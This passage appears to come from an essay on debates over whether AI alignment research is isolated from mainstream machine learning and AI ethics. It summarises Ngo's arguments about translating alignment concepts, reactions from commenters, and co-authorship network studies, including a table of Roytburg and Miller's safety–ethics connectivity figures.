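Ngo thinks alignment researchers should have paid less attention to mainstream concepts. Machine learning researchers used to set a system's goals through a reward function, and he recalls that many could make little sense of telling an AI what to do in plain language. Language models have since made this routine. He counts it, along with situational awareness, as a case where alignment researchers had the better concepts. He attributes the earlier resistance partly to real difficulty in communicating and partly to what accepting these ideas would have meant for people's identities and career plans.

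Ngo also thinks that translating the ideas into machine learning terms damaged them. "Goal misgeneralization" suggests that there is a correct way to generalize and that the system missed it. Ngo thinks the deeper problem is that correct generalization isn't well defined, as in the red-door maze. He would have protected such ideas from mainstream criticism while they were still fragile. He is less sure that translation harmed "out-of-context reasoning", Owain Evans's term for a model's use of information from its training that isn't in the prompt, because it seems to have helped people run interesting experiments.

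The same could be said for goal misgeneralization, since translating the idea made the CoinRun experiments possible. Ngo also chose his successful examples with hindsight. A fair test of his advice would count the protected ideas that came to nothing as well as those that language models vindicated.

Commenters supported parts of Ngo's account. One, leogao, said that OpenAI's project on weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one, had deliberately put alignment in terms that machine learning researchers could work on, and that this had not worked. But leogao dismissed one of the alternatives Ngo praises, research that treats a model as having personas, as "unfalsifiable just so stories". Another commenter guessed that this research had helped guide Evans's experiments.

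Ngo also considers some of alignment's current terms, such as "scheming", too vague to support clear thinking. A critic answered that researchers already treat scheming as more than a yes-or-no matter, and that experiments needn't wait for a settled definition of alignment. Someone who worked on embodied cognition, the theory that thinking depends on the body and its surroundings, reported that even alignment researchers found her starting point unfamiliar. Alignment researchers once struggled to explain themselves to machine learning researchers, but that experience doesn't seem to have made it much easier for outsiders to explain their ideas to them.

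A similar argument is going on inside the alignment community. An organizer of ILIAD, a conference that favors theoretical work, worried that some of his colleagues were becoming more dismissive of mainstream ideas. He quoted the researcher Adam Shai, who thought that people who reject the mainstream approach have to do better themselves, and that experiments are one of the main ways to check ideas against reality. Another researcher replied that theory was much more neglected, so an extra person would add more there. She also worried that as mainstream methods took over, theorists would find it harder to attract talent and keep their discussion coherent.

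Casper and Ngo disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Casper wants alignment researchers to read more widely, while Ngo regrets the effort those researchers spent restating their ideas for an unsympathetic audience. Researchers could read more widely without writing for that audience, and Ngo himself values the pressure to ground ideas in existing literature.

### What researchers have measured

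Nearly all of this evidence is anecdotal. In 2024, Ahmed and colleagues published an ethnography of the AI safety community associated with effective altruism, based on its forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), they found close-knit networks, shared jargon, heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a risk that everyone would come to think alike. These findings agree with Casper's description but don't show how much work researchers repeated.

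*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) concludes that AI safety is a natural extension of traditional work on safe technology. It maps which terms occur together in the titles and abstracts of peer-reviewed safety papers. The clusters include trust and accountability, safe reinforcement learning, and the robustness of classifiers. But the map leaves out the forum posts that critics complain about most, because it covers only peer-reviewed papers. Papers can also share terms without citing one another.

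The largest study of collaboration measures a different divide, between AI safety and AI ethics, which focuses on present harms such as biased decisions. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 on safety or ethics. They classed papers that matched only one field's keywords as pure safety or pure ethics, and the remaining 609 as mixed.

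Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1 percent of collaborations were between people on the same side. The percentages reported for each side imply that this share would have been about half if people had chosen collaborators regardless of field. The figures add up exactly if the calculation includes only authors assigned to a side. But 51 percent of the authors had mixed records, and leaving them out would make the divide look wider than it is.

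Roytburg and Miller also traced chains of co-authors, in which A and C are two links apart if both have written with B. They randomly shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels while keeping the network the same, to isolate the effect of the divide itself.

| Measure | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Safety–ethics pairs connected within five links | 16.9% | 21.5% |
| Shortest safety–ethics chains that run through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
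| Shortest safety–ethics chains that run through the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |

The first row supports Roytburg and Miller's claim that the two groups are harder to connect than chance would predict. The other rows are weaker evidence for their claim that contact depends on a few unusual go-betweens, because prolific authors link almost as many pairs when the labels are random. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that co-authorship doesn't capture the influence of work people have only read. They also excluded preprints, and every paper in their sample appeared at an academic conference, so the study can't measure how isolated the alignment forums are.

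Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of citations or co-authorship between alignment research and the rest of machine learning. Such a study would need a baseline, because academic subfields also neglect one another, as Saphra's count of references to vision and language conferences showed. A gap between alignment and language research would be little evidence that alignment is unusually isolated if the gap between vision and language research were just as wide.

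There are signs that the separate research communities are mixing in interpretability. In August 2025 Anthropic and Goodfire, an interpretability company, organized a meeting of academic and industry researchers on the next five years of the field. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a discussion paper for the meeting, Potts (2025) wrote that "all of us in the field" were used to skepticism and dismissal. He had helped develop causal abstraction, which one of Casper's readers thought safety researchers were ignoring.
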